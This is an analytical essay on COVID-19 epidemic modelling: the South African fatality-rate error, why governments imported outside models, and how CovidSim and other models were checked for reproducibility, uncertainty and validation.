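The first infections in a country usually go unnoticed, so modellers have to guess when the virus arrived. If they choose too late a date, as happened in Imperial's British simulation, the projected peak is also too late and hospitals have less time to prepare than they expect. Report 12 mostly avoided this problem because its final-size equations contain no dates, and measures in its suppression scenarios began when weekly deaths passed a threshold rather than on a set date.

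Starting from deaths creates a different bias. In the example above, one death stands for about 106 infections in the older population and about 400 in the younger one with good care. Therefore, a young country that waits for the same death rate as an old one acts when it has nearly four times as many infections. Walker and colleagues found that in poorer countries, intensive care could already be full by the time deaths reached the threshold.

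The last step is to run scenarios. With R0 at 3.0, the main ones in Report 12 were:

- no action, with about 40 million deaths
- social distancing by everyone, which saved 16 million lives
- distancing with extra protection for the over-70s, which saved 20 million
- early suppression, starting at 0.2 deaths per 100,000 people a week, with 1.9 million deaths
- later suppression, starting at 1.6 deaths per 100,000 a week, with 10.5 million deaths

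The suppression figures cover only 250 days, so they leave out deaths from any later rebound.

The scenarios also assume people everywhere can comply equally well. Suppression meant a 75% cut in contacts in every country, and protecting the over-70s meant a 60% cut in theirs. It is much harder to isolate a grandmother who shares a house with seven relatives, or to keep a street trader at home. Walker acknowledges in *Science* that informal work may limit what such measures can achieve, so the projected benefits are probably too large for poor countries. Even with full compliance, protecting the old reduced projected deaths by a median of 33% in low-income countries and 60% in high-income ones.

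The no-action scenario probably overestimates deaths everywhere, because people stay at home when they see others dying. The recorded death toll is not a fair test of the scenario, just as it is not a fair test of the estimate of half a million deaths in Britain.

### The South African mortality error

South Africa built its own model but still had to borrow severity estimates. The South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium's *Estimating cases for COVID-19 in South Africa*, released in May 2020, used Chinese death rates by age, adapted to the South African population. It assumed that 75% of infections would cause no symptoms or very mild ones, and projected between 34,000 and 50,000 deaths by November.

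In a September update, the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium said that its May fatality rates had accounted incorrectly for asymptomatic cases, an error it had corrected in June. Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues (2023) write in *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning* that the error came from misinterpreting international data on case fatality, the only data they had in March and April.

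Judging by the published numbers, the modellers seem to have mistakenly allowed twice for people without symptoms. The first version assumed that 0.30–0.41% of cases would be fatal. Applying Verity and colleagues' estimates to South Africa's age structure gives roughly 0.4% of *all infections*, so a rate of that size already allows for people without symptoms. But the modellers seem to have applied it only to the 25% of infected people who had symptoms. The model projected about 50 million infections. A quarter of those, multiplied by 0.35%, gives about 44,000 deaths, which is within the published range.

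The error was hard to notice because another error nearly cancelled it out. By September, the consortium had fitted the model to local hospital data and excess deaths, and estimated that the first wave would end with about 16 million infections and 37,000 deaths, an IFR of 0.23%. The May model had projected three times as many infections with well under half the fatality rate. Meyer-Rath and colleagues remark that the two death totals were very similar, but the match was luck. If they had corrected only the fatality rate, the May projection would have risen to well over 100,000 deaths.

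The model's projected death toll could be plausible even when its other outputs, which officials used for budgeting, were wrong. The first version projected a peak need for 24,000 to 32,000 intensive care beds. The September estimate was that patients had needed just over 2,000 and used about 1,100.

Meyer-Rath and colleagues argue that ready-made models from richer countries are an inferior option for poorer ones, and cite their own mortality error as an example. I don't think the error supports the argument very well, because the model was South African. They had imported a parameter, which any model has to do when there are no local deaths to learn from.

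### Shared code with local parameters

The CoMo Consortium, whose model the Ghanaian project used, instead shared its code and left people in each country to set the parameters. *Modelling the COVID-19 pandemic in context* (Aguas, White and colleagues, 2020) describes how the consortium began in March 2020, after governments in several poorer countries had asked local experts for advice and those experts had turned to a modelling group at Oxford for help. The group wrote an age-structured SEIR model with a hospital component and built a web application for it, where users enter their own population, disease parameters and hospital capacity, along with up to 30 periods of control measures. The developers also met each national team at least once to discuss its assumptions.

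Teams used the model in three ways. Countries with experienced modellers ran it to cross-check their own models. Countries where people could program but had no time to write a model from scratch adapted the code. Brazil's team added a method for fitting the model to data and simplified the hospital component, while Nigeria's changed the age groups to match the national surveillance system. Countries with little modelling or programming capacity entered local values into the web application.

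Local teams could also have the shared model changed, which was not possible for countries that relied only on their figures in the Report 12 spreadsheet. Afghanistan and Timor-Leste were worried about returning migrants, so the developers added a setting for the number of infections arriving each day. The standard model could not represent Syrian refugee camps, so a group of members built a separate one.

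It is less clear how much governments used the results. Aguas and colleagues, who belong to the consortium, list 29 countries and regions by how far modellers had got with policymakers. Modellers in 13 of them had presented results to officials at least once. The health ministry had made decisions based on the model only in Kyrgyzstan and the Indonesian province of North Sumatra. They admit that the approach depends on whether the local expert can reach policymakers and obtain data.

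Being able to change a parameter is also little help to a team without local data to set it. Aguas and colleagues cite an early estimate of 0.20% for the average IFR, less than a third of Verity and colleagues' figure for China. A team in a country with few recorded deaths had little basis for choosing between the two, and using the higher one more than tripled its projected death toll.

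## Why governments turned to outside models

Governments in both rich and poor countries normally relied on modellers from outside government during the pandemic. Most modellers worked at universities or research institutes in all the systems that Hadley and colleagues compared, except those of Canada, Colombia and Peru. A lack of modellers in the health ministry therefore doesn't fully explain why a country imported a model from abroad, because its universities may still have had some.

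At least seven reasons could explain why governments used outside models, from a shortage of modellers to a wish for political cover. Several of them explain why a ministry looked outside government but not why it looked abroad.

### Whom the researchers asked

In 2020 the Gates Foundation, the World Bank, WHO, the Thai government and several aid agencies set up the COVID-19 Multi-Model Comparison Collaboration (CMCC) to help officials in poorer countries use models. Its policy group held regular online consultations and ran two online surveys. *Recalibrating the notion of modelling for policymaking during pandemics* (Teerawattananon, KC and colleagues, 2022) reports that the surveys went to decision-makers in low- and middle-income countries, modellers and researchers, and international funders. The results fed into the CMCC's *Guidance on Use of Modelling for Policy Responses to COVID-19*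 (2020), which warns that the surveys were not representative because they circulated through the CMCC's networks. The guidance includes only some quotations from the surveys and a list of the questions respondents wanted models to answer.

The policy group's members came from Thailand, India, Iran, Pakistan, Hong Kong, South Africa's treasury, the city of Bogotá, and the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. South Africa, Iran, Hong Kong and Bogotá all had their own models. The group was therefore better placed to explain what was wrong with imported models than why a country without modellers would use one.

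Owek, Guleid and colleagues (2024) consulted more widely for *Lessons learned from COVID-19 modelling efforts for policy decision-making*. They report engaging 147 researchers and 57 policy actors from 28 countries, 20 of them low- or middle-income. In 2022 they received 69 responses to a survey, interviewed 25 people and began a series of three workshops, which had 110 participants in all. The survey responses, interviews and workshop participants add up to 204, the same as the total of researchers and policy actors, so that total probably counts some people more than once. According to their preprint, 19 of the 69 survey responses came from Kenya, including 8 of the 22 from policymakers. A fifth of policymakers in the survey results is therefore four or five people, perhaps two of them Kenyan.

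A third project covered fewer countries in more depth. In *Understanding evidence ecosystems*, Sié, Fofana and colleagues (2024) collected 147 survey responses in Burkina Faso, Nigeria and India, and interviewed 83 people in those countries and Kenya. The interviewees were modellers, decision-makers and the people who carry results between them.

These projects studied what officials needed and what helped or hindered the use of modelling. None was designed to find out why governments chose outside models, so most of their evidence about motives is indirect.

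### Too few modellers and too little time

In March 2020 ministers had days to decide, and a ministry that had no modellers in January could not have trained any by then, because the training takes years. Silal and colleagues list calculus, differential equations, statistics and scientific programming as subjects people need to know before they start to specialise. After that, modellers need experience of particular diseases and of explaining results to officials.

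Many people who worked on the pandemic response in poorer countries say governments turned to outside models because they lacked local modelling capacity. The CMCC guidance says that decision-makers in countries with no local model tended to rely on global models from rich countries, and suggests that a lack of capacity and funding was probably a major obstacle to building local ones. *Framework to guide the use of mathematical modelling in evidence-based policy decision-making* (Oliwa, Guleid and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the reliance on external modellers to insufficient local capacity. An African policymaker told Owek and colleagues that "we as a country, kept waiting" for researchers to advise which model to use and what would work where.

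Most of the people who reported a shortage of modellers were also arguing for money to train more, so they had a reason to stress it. Teerawattananon and colleagues write more cautiously that a lack of technical capacity and the need for urgent decisions "may be contributing" to the reliance on models from rich countries.

Sié and colleagues found local modellers in all four countries they studied, which is the main evidence against a simple shortage of them. Even in Burkina Faso, one of the poorest countries in the world, national research institutes and universities did almost all the modelling. One modeller there said the ministry had used their COVID-19 model. However, WHO's vaccine research advisers heard a different account in September 2023, at a session on modelling in Burkina Faso and Cameroon. According to the *Report from the World Health Organization’s immunization and vaccines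 related implementation research* advisory committee, few COVID-19 modelling efforts in the African region had involved local modellers.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if countries were short of modellers' working hours. One Kenyan modelling group had only eight people, all part-time because they had other duties, a member told Sié and colleagues. A group like that appears on a map of a country's modelling capacity, but it can't produce weekly projections for a cabinet. The researchers also started from a list of seven countries that were priorities for the Gates Foundation or already known for modelling, so they were unlikely to find one with no modellers at all.

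In rich countries, the shortage of modellers inside government explains why governments went to universities, but not why any of them would import a model. Britain, France and Japan had few or no government modellers who could have done the work, but all three found modellers elsewhere in their own countries.

### Free projections, already made

Governments could find out how bad the epidemic might get without commissioning their own models. Besides Imperial's global projections, a model from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine covered more than 120 low- and middle-income countries by August 2020, according to the CMCC. Imperial's public website for poorer countries also gave scenarios of hospital demand over the next 28 days. Research grants, aid agencies and charities had funded models like these, so governments could use the results without paying for them.

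Published projections were most useful at the start of the epidemic. The CMCC guidance describes how officials' questions changed as it went on. At first they wanted to know the worst case, which a global model can roughly estimate from a country's population and age structure. Then they wanted to compare measures, then to forecast the next few weeks, and finally to find out how to reopen schools safely. Answering each later question requires more local data and more conversation with the modellers than the one before.

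Officials soon found that ready-made results didn't meet all their needs. One respondent to the CMCC's surveys wanted models of regions within their country to decide where to send staff and supplies. Others asked about slums and refugee camps, or about the harm to other health services. The guidance notes that international models used broad scenarios that often didn't match conditions in South Africa, which had locked down strictly and early. The academic groups behind the global models had little capacity to adapt them for individual countries.

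Sié and colleagues found that some decision-makers thought models built only on foreign data were of limited value. They quote a Nigerian decision-maker who complained that nobody knew how many people were being born or dying in the country, or their ages, and asked where the data for a model would come from. A Nigerian team building its own model would have lacked the same data.

Governments sometimes used models built by consultancies, which suggests that convenience and a ready answer mattered more than price. Cooper/Smith, a data analytics consultancy, developed a model for Malawi that projected infections, deaths, hospital admissions and the effects of different measures. The CMCC reports that Malawi's health ministry used it to inform a decision to lock down, which a court then overturned. The guidance also lists Boston Consulting Group among the organisations with international models.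 Neither example includes a contract or a price, so they don't show how often governments paid for such models.

### A supplier with more requests than it could handle

The best first-hand account of what governments asked for comes from EpidemicForecasting.org, a small volunteer project. Its founder, Jan Kulveit (Jan K on the Effective Altruism Forum), left his AI safety research for a year to work on the pandemic. He started the project after trying for about two weeks to persuade people in better positions to do something similar. He recruited colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and friends from the Czech branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

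Kulveit expected academic modellers to concentrate on prestigious clients such as the American CDC and the British advisory committees. That would leave decision-makers in developing countries, where most of the world's people live, with too few forecasts. He also expected that modellers would not share raw results, that non-specialists would have no practical way to compare models, and that many models would lack the scenarios decision-makers need.

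The project ran a public dashboard and gave decision-makers free, customised advice. The dashboard estimated the true number of infections in most countries and showed what might happen with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. The team asked skilled forecasters to estimate infections in a few countries, extended those estimates to the rest with simple models, and fed the results into a large epidemic model. The dashboard spread widely online in some countries, though not in English-speaking ones.

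Requests for advice soon exceeded what the team could handle, so it chose clients by size. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined the Africa CDC's modelling consortium. It turned away the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people, some countries with more than 10 million, and various charities and other organisations.

Kulveit writes of his predictions, "In hindsight, this was all correct". He is judging his own project after the events, and he says confidentiality agreements limit what he can disclose. He does not say how many requests there were or name the ministries he turned away, and a fairly small number of requests can overwhelm a team of volunteers.

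His main prediction was also wrong in one respect, because a prestigious academic group did model the developing world early on, in Imperial's Report 12. But if the prediction is about customised advice, other evidence supports it. Although general projections were plentiful, ministries had trouble finding someone to answer their own questions. The CMCC found that the big groups could not respond to countries case by case. As late as October 2020, *Response strategies for COVID-19 epidemics in African settings*, a modelling study, ended with a call for scientists worldwide to offer real-time modelling to African countries that did not yet have the expertise.

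Only about 14 countries have more than 100 million people, and all of them have universities with mathematicians. The ministry of the one that asked a group of foreign volunteers for help is therefore unlikely to have done so because nobody in the country could write an SEIR model. More likely, it didn't know whom to ask at home, didn't trust the answer, or wanted a second opinion. Choosing clients by size also put small countries at a disadvantage again, although they were the most likely to have no modellers.

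### Famous institutions and donors

Another explanation is that officials listened to Imperial, IHME or Oxford because of their reputations. A minister can defend a decision based on a famous university's projection more easily than one based on an unknown lecturer's. WHO and the World Bank may also have passed these groups' projections on to governments that depended on the two organisations for advice and money.

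*The need to return to the basics of predictive modelling*, a commentary from August 2020, makes the most direct accusation, that the few centres with the most computing power were self-appointed "gate-keepers" who made it difficult for new modellers to enter the field. It also complains that powerful technology won more attention than knowledge of a country. The commentary is an argument rather than a study. Computing power also seems an unlikely source of these centres' authority, since Imperial made its global projections with compartmental models, which need far less of it than individual-based simulations. If there were gatekeepers, their reputation and connections probably mattered more than their computing power.

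According to Oliwa and colleagues, most of the money for modelling in most of the countries that earlier research covered came from foreign governments' aid agencies and from international organisations such as WHO, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation. They warn that modellers may then follow the funders' priorities instead of local ones. The Gates Foundation also helped fund the CMCC. Imperial researchers worked in the secretariats of two of the CMCC's three groups, and its modelling group included people from Imperial and IHME. Some of the people helping poorer countries choose between models therefore worked for institutions whose models were among the choices.

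However, there is no sign that this biased the CMCC's advice towards famous models. Teerawattananon and colleagues call for models that countries own themselves, which is the opposite of what a gatekeeper would want. A connection between a donor and a university is also not evidence that any minister deferred to either.

Evidence also suggests that any deference among officials did not last. The same commentary reports that several African countries turned to their own academic institutions after the best-known models seemed to have overestimated the epidemic. EpidemicForecasting.org received more requests than it could meet, even though it was new and had no reputation in epidemiology. It is an imperfect counterexample, because its link to Oxford may have helped.

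### Officials who could not judge between models

For an official who cannot tell which of three conflicting projections is best, choosing the one from the most famous institution is a sensible shortcut. This explanation is closely related to the one based on institutional authority, but it differs in implying that training officials to assess models should reduce their reliance on famous institutions. Training would change little if the problem were pressure from donors.

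There is good evidence that many officials struggled with epidemic models. The CMCC guidance describes models as a "black box" to people who don't build them, and says that modellers had several guides to good practice while decision-makers had none on how to assess an epidemic model. Models could not answer many of the questions that respondents sent to the CMCC, such as how long immunity lasts or what share of infections cause no symptoms, because modellers need that information before they run a model.

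The CMCC tried to fill the gap with a flowchart and a list of six things to look for in a modelling report. An official should check that:

- the report states the decision and how the modellers turned it into a research question
- it justifies the choice of model
- it says which data are local
- it describes how the modellers validated the model
- it explains what the uncertainty means for the decision
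- it declares funding and conflicts of interest

This is sensible advice, but it came out in August 2020, months after most governments had made their first decisions.

In the survey by Owek and colleagues, about a third of policymakers reported understanding the results modellers had shown them, and nearly a tenth, or about two people, admitted difficulty. The second figure is probably an underestimate, since few officials like to tell researchers that they didn't understand a briefing. About a third of the researchers thought policymakers had read and understood their reports.

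A Kenyan modeller told Sié and colleagues that some groups sent results straight to policymakers without sharing their code or assumptions. When the messages conflicted, other modellers could not compare the models to find the problem. The modeller said this was worst at the start of the pandemic, before most of the groups had come together.

Rich countries had a similar problem. *Navigating the crisis*, a study based on dozens of interviews with senior officials and others, mostly in richer countries, found that the core of government was often weak at combining different kinds of evidence, even where it had strong sources of advice. Britain was better equipped than most. Hadley and colleagues report that the civil servants who ran its modelling committee had a lot of modelling experience. These officials agreed the wording of slide headings with the Cabinet Office because they assumed some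 readers would look at nothing else.

The evidence is much weaker for the second half of the explanation, that officials then chose by international reputation. When Owek and colleagues asked what made policymakers use a result, respondents described trust built over years of working together. One African researcher said of the government that "they knew they could rely on us". This kind of reputation favours local modellers whom the ministry already knows. Officials who cannot judge models therefore turn to imported ones only where they have no trusted modeller nearby.

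### Local modellers without access

Some countries had capable modellers, but their governments did not listen to them. In the survey by Owek and colleagues, only 20% of researchers said they had a working relationship with policymakers before the pandemic, and around a quarter said they had needed to build new ones. A Latin American researcher said the government had "completely ignored" scientists' advice. A researcher in Asia described groups that went to the media in frustration because they could not reach policymakers. Public pressure then sometimes forced officials to listen.

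In Burkina Faso, modellers without a direct link to the government reached it almost entirely through intermediaries. Sié and colleagues list these as government agencies, civil society groups, international charities and UN agencies. A local result could therefore reach the ministry by the same route as a foreign one and have no advantage over it.

Access to data also mattered. A local team's main advantage over Imperial should be local data, such as hospital admissions, test results by district, and deaths that have not yet reached an international database. Silal and colleagues report that South Africa severely restricted data sharing early in the pandemic, and that the national health department wanted to be seen as the only authoritative source. Researchers without access have to use the same public figures as everybody else, and a team in London with more staff can do the same work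 faster.

South African modellers complained about "helicopter researchers" from rich countries, who took datasets and left local scientists unable to analyse them. In such cases the foreign team has better data, so the usual argument for a local model favours the foreign one instead.

Domestic modellers in rich countries could also face obstacles in reaching ministers. British academics had limited access to some parts of government, and Hadley and colleagues describe how the official who co-chaired the modelling committee carried the academics' findings there. However, this obstacle didn't lead Britain to import a model.

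The objection to this explanation is that a government that ignores its own scientists may be ignoring scientists in general. The Latin American researcher did not say that the government preferred an outside model. Other governments clearly did work with their own modellers. In Nigeria, a decision-maker told Sié and colleagues that modellers and policymakers met every Tuesday evening to work on models together. South Africa formed its consortium within weeks, despite problems with its data, because the government had used the same groups before.

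### Slow contracts and small grants

To set up a new local modelling team, a government has to find money, invite bids and sign a contract, and a research funder has to review proposals. If either process takes three months, the first wave may be over before the team starts work. A large foreign group with long-term funding can move its existing staff to the new problem.

The only direct evidence of slow procurement comes from Kulveit, who offered his team's advice for free to avoid it. This shows that one supplier expected delays, but not how long any contract took. He also had an interest in explaining why governments needed a group like his.

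The indirect evidence is better on grants than on procurement. A Nigerian modeller told Sié and colleagues that the grant you get determines whether you model at all. The Kenyan modeller with eight part-time colleagues blamed funding through small projects, and contrasted it with the long-term funding that Imperial and the London School receive. In India, an official health technology assessment took more than a year, and the ministry made its decision before it was finished. That assessment was for the maternal and child health division, so it shows that commissioned research can arrive too late for a decision, but not that COVID-19 models did.

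Slow funding probably did more damage before 2020 than during it, because many modellers started work without waiting for money. Oliwa and colleagues report that some researchers in poorer countries worked under pressure without a salary. Before the pandemic, slow funding kept teams small, leaving too few people to call on in March 2020. On that reading, it is a cause of the shortage of modellers rather than a separate reason for importing models.

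### Political cover

Closing schools and shops takes away people's income and freedom, so a politician who orders it may prefer to say that the science left no choice. An outside estimate would support that claim because the politician's own staff did not produce it. A foreign estimate might support it even more because the modellers have no stake in local politics.

The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet argues in *Depoliticising through Expertise* (Global Challenges, 2020) that the use of models turned a political question, about what people should give up and for whom, into a technical one about curves and hospital beds. Projections suited this purpose because they are easy to communicate, easy to transfer between countries and seem apolitical. Claiming to know what lay ahead also gave governments extra authority. The drawback, in her view, was that philosophers, social scientists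 and ordinary doctors had little say, and that governments avoided a wider debate with the public. She does not claim that the models were wrong or that the decisions were bad.

Her June 2020 essay offers an interpretation, without interviews or documents to show what politicians intended. She also gives a counterexample from Germany, where the government asked ethicists for recommendations and they called for a political debate about whether strict lockdowns were legitimate.

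Some evidence fits the idea that governments used models to justify their decisions. According to the CMCC, President Cyril Ramaphosa told South Africans that models were the primary basis for his government's decisions, yet a government official told Silal and colleagues that the decisions were "considerably politically motivated". When Hadley and colleagues asked people about their biggest mistake with modelling, one of the 20 published answers was using worst-case scenarios to justify actions, especially in public, and another was the risk of making models the primary reason for a lockdown.

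But a politician who sincerely relied on a model would have given much the same speech as one who wanted political cover. Telling them apart requires evidence such as minutes showing that a cabinet had decided on a lockdown before it saw the projections, or that officials asked several groups for projections and published only the one that suited them. The South African example also involves a domestic model, so it isn't evidence that a foreign one provides better cover. In Malawi, a court overturned the lockdown despite a consultancy's model.

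### Rich and poor countries

In rich countries, the best explanation is that governments had few modellers of their own and universities had many. Most of these governments used models built outside government but within their own country, so free global projections and donor influence explain little. Officials there also had difficulty weighing evidence, but this mainly affected how they used the advice they got.

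The strongest explanation for why poorer countries used outside models is that they had little modelling capacity of their own and free results were already online. Both conditions mattered, because a country without modellers could import only projections that someone had already made, while countries with well-connected teams, such as South Africa, had less use for global ones. Having modellers who could not reach the ministry or get its data had much the same effect as having too few. These barriers probably matter most in large middle-income countries, which rarely lack mathematicians.

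The other explanations for why governments imported models are largely conjecture. It is well documented that officials had trouble judging models, but not that this led them to choose famous institutions. Donors' ties to the big modelling groups are also well documented, but their effect on any particular ministry is not. The explanation that procurement was slow rests on one supplier's expectation, and the explanation that governments wanted political cover rests on an essay and a few suggestive remarks.

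## How the models were checked before use

Officials who cannot judge between two models can still ask which checks each has passed. In March 2020, most models had passed very few. The CMCC pointed out that the emergency made peer review and validation very difficult, and many countries had too few deaths to test a model against.

Outsiders later took an unusually close look at CovidSim, the Imperial simulation behind Report 9. The table lists five checks a model should pass before a government relies on it and shows how CovidSim did on each.

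| Check | On 16 March 2020 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives the same answer twice | Only Imperial could test this | Outsiders confirmed it, though not on every computer |
| An outsider can reproduce the results | Impossible, because the code was private | A Cambridge researcher did so by June 2020 |
| The output fits data that the team did not use to build the model | Britain had too few deaths for a test | It fitted poorly in a 2021 study |
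| The modellers state how uncertain the results are | Results for several values of R0, with no probabilities | The same 2021 study calculated ranges |
| The model suits the country and the question | Yes, for comparing measures in Britain and the United States | Each new country needs its own check |

### The code behind Report 9

Imperial released CovidSim's code in April 2020, after Britain had locked down. Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, note that the public code differed from the version that produced the report's tables. They also found no public document stating which code produced which result.

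Software engineers who read the code called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Horner and Symons criticised it more systematically by comparing the public files with an international standard. The standard divides a software project into specification, two stages of design, programming, testing and maintenance, each with its own documents. In their view, epidemic models that guide policy should meet the standards engineers apply to aircraft and car controls, because errors in either can kill many people.

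CovidSim fell well short of that standard. Horner and Symons counted about 11,000 statements in roughly 30 files, with half of them in a single file. About half of the code was extremely complex, mostly because of nested conditions, and such code tends to contain more errors. They found no public specification, design document, test plan or maintenance manual. The code's style led them to think it descended from a program that one developer had written in the early 2000s.

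They acknowledge that Imperial may have had some of these documents privately, that no law required it to publish them, and that most scientific software also falls short of the standard. To meet it in full, CovidSim would have needed about 2,200 pages of detailed design, by their rule of thumb of ten pages for each page of code (about 50 statements). Nobody could have written that much in March 2020. But the program's ancestor was well over a decade old, so there had been time to produce a short specification and a set of automatic tests, which would probably have answered many of the programmers' complaints.

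Messy code can still give correct answers. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, reran the Imperial analysis for CODECHECK, a scheme in which reviewers run the code behind research and certify its output. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes his certificate: "I was able to reproduce the results". He used the reworked program and files that the Imperial team had supplied. The University of Cambridge made clear that he did not review the epidemiology, so a program with the wrong fatality ratio would have received the same certificate if it produced the published numbers.

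A simulation like CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. It should produce exactly the same epidemic each time it is run with the same starting number for its random draws, and a slightly different epidemic if that number changes. When Eglen checked a later Imperial model of the United States, his figures differed a little from the published ones because of this randomness, according to Imperial College London's *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck*.

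Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, also tried the original, private version. They reproduced Report 9 exactly in a cloud computing environment but not on a Linux machine. For one scenario with strict suppression, the original had given 8,700 deaths, while the newer version, which can average over several random runs, gives 9,500. This 9% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how deadly the virus was.

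Code quality also matters more for some results than for others. Readers can check the estimate of half a million British deaths with the final-size equation. No such short formula gives the effect of combining household quarantine with social distancing, so those results depend much more on the program being correct.

### Six thousand runs

Edeling and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much CovidSim's results would change if its inputs were somewhat wrong. A Royal Society team set up to help with pandemic modelling commissioned the work, as Edeling and Crommelin explain in a shorter account.

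They counted 940 inputs in the program's files, although many, such as the vaccination settings, had no effect on the COVID-19 simulations. They chose 60 to test, with advice from the Imperial team. Three rounds of trial runs narrowed these to the 19 that affected the output most.

The researchers gave each input a range of equally likely values instead of a single value, then ran the program with many different combinations to see how widely the projected deaths varied. They could not try every combination, because even three values for each of 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. They started with one central value for each input, checked where a simple approximation of the program did worst, added more values there, and repeated the process. This took about 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

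Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. The distancing and closures started when weekly intensive care admissions passed one threshold and stopped when admissions fell below another. In the table, "spread" means the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
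| Weekly intensive care cases that start the measures | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that end them | 15 | 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of projected deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Magnification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

The widely quoted figure of 300% comes from the strict scenario and means that the output varied about three times as much as the inputs. Epidemic models magnify errors in their inputs because infections grow exponentially. Infections that double every 3 days multiply 1,024-fold in 30 days, but making the doubling time 10% longer, at 3.3 days, nearly halves that increase to about 545-fold.

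Magnification of two or three times is less alarming than it sounds, because any model whose output depends on several uncertain inputs will show some magnification by this measure. For example, simply multiplying three independent inputs, each with a spread of 20%, gives a result with a spread of about 35%.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the strict scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The first mattered mainly during the epidemic's early growth. The other two depend on how people behave and how well a government carries out its policies, which nobody in Britain could have measured by 16 March. Inputs describing geography and places had comparatively little effect, although simulating places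 in detail is one of the main reasons for building such a complicated model.

Report 9's figures were also near the optimistic end of the range. In the strict scenario, the average across runs was almost twice the published 8,700 deaths, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other plausible inputs the model could reach it in under 200. Edeling and Crommelin argue that ranges matter most when there is a hard limit, such as the number of intensive care beds. A single projection can fall below the limit even if there is a considerable chance of exceeding it.

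Edeling and colleagues compared both scenarios with the deaths recorded in Britain, and even the wide ranges did not capture them well. The strict scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. In both scenarios, the epidemic grew too slowly at first, which suggests that it began earlier than Imperial assumed.

### What a poor fit proves

One could reply that nobody can validate a scenario like a forecast. The two scenarios assume that Britain switches its measures on and off according to intensive-care admissions, which it did not do. Edeling and colleagues accept the point, but stress that Report 9 never claimed to match the deaths of the following months and that its main message was the need to combine several measures. The CMCC's *Model Fitness-for-Purpose Assessment Report* (2020) makes the more general point that once a government has chosen a policy, nobody can observe what would have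 happened under the others.

This is a good defence of the published numbers but only a partial defence of the model. A researcher can test the model by entering the measures a country actually took, with their dates, and checking whether it produces roughly the right number of deaths. If it doesn't, its estimates for untried policies deserve less trust. Edeling and colleagues partly did this by estimating the intensive care thresholds from data, but the results hardly changed. A fair test would also require adjusting the starting date and the other assumptions that define the scenario.

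Modellers can also test parts of a scenario before the whole of it comes true. If they assume that 70% of households will comply with case isolation, they can check that with a survey within weeks.

### Report 13 and the effect of lockdowns

Varying a model's inputs does not test whether its equations are right. Another Imperial study, Report 13, shows how much a model's results can depend on them. Seth Flaxman and colleagues published it on 30 March 2020, and a version followed in *Nature* that June. They worked backwards from deaths in 11 European countries to estimate how fast the virus had been spreading several weeks earlier. They assumed that the reproduction number changed immediately when a government introduced a measure, and at no other time. In the *Nature* version, they concluded that lockdowns had by far the largest effect, cutting transmission by about 80%.

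The result was easy to reproduce. Eglen (2020) checked the journal version on 13 June and reproduced all the main findings after several hours of computing. The only figure from the model that he could not reproduce was a supplementary one, because its code was missing.

The dispute was over whether modellers could tell from death counts which measure had worked. Most of these governments closed schools, banned events and ordered lockdowns within a couple of weeks. If the reproduction number fell from 3.5 to 0.7, a cut of 80%, the lockdown might have achieved all of it, or three measures might each have cut transmission by 42% (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.2). If the measures came only days apart, deaths would follow much the same pattern in both cases, because the time from infection to death varies so much between patients. The estimated effect of each measure then depends largely on the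 modellers' other assumptions.

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues made this objection in *Nature* in December 2020, using Sweden as an example. Sweden had no lockdown, yet transmission fell there too. In the Imperial model, the ban on public events accounted for most of the Swedish fall but had almost no effect in other countries. Flaxman and colleagues had allowed the last measure in each country to have an extra effect specific to that country, and in Sweden the last measure was the ban.

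Vincent Chin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with another from Imperial, which linked transmission to data on people's movements. The second model found little or no benefit from lockdowns, because it estimated that transmission had already dropped before they began. This doesn't prove that lockdowns were useless, since people may have moved around less partly because they expected one, and a model based on movement cannot easily separate that from voluntary caution. But two models from the same university gave nearly opposite answers, and a minister could not have learned this from the uncertainty range of either one.

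The best way to separate the effects of the measures was to study more countries that had introduced them in different orders. Jan Brauner and colleagues, including Jan Kulveit of EpidemicForecasting.org, did this with 41 countries. They found large effects from closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing most face-to-face businesses. Adding a stay-at-home order had comparatively little further effect. They could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because countries had closed both at almost the same time.

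Brauner and colleagues' findings conflict with Report 13, by Flaxman and colleagues, less than they seem to. The lockdowns in Report 13 usually included business closures and strict limits on gatherings, which Brauner and colleagues counted separately. A government could reasonably have used either study to decide whether to lock down, but it could not have used Report 13 to decide which restriction to lift first.

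### How many modellers reported validation

CovidSim was not unusual in lacking validation. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (Von Hoene, Von Hoene et al., 2025) reviewed 536 studies from January 2020 to December 2023 that used individual-based (or "agent-based") models to simulate the spread of COVID-19. Two reviewers read each study and recorded which checks it described.

| Practice | Share of the 536 studies |
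|---|---|
| Claimed to be useful for policy or to other researchers | 66% |
| Described calibration | 49% |
| Shared the code | 41% |
| Described a sensitivity analysis | 39% |
| Described validation | 35% |
| Involved officials or other users in the modelling | 14% |
| Described verification | 13% |
| Described verification, calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation together | 2% |

Validation rose from 22% of the studies published in 2020 to 43% of those published in 2023, so it was least common when governments most needed the models. The earliest study in the review was published on 20 May 2020, and publications peaked in the third quarter of 2021.

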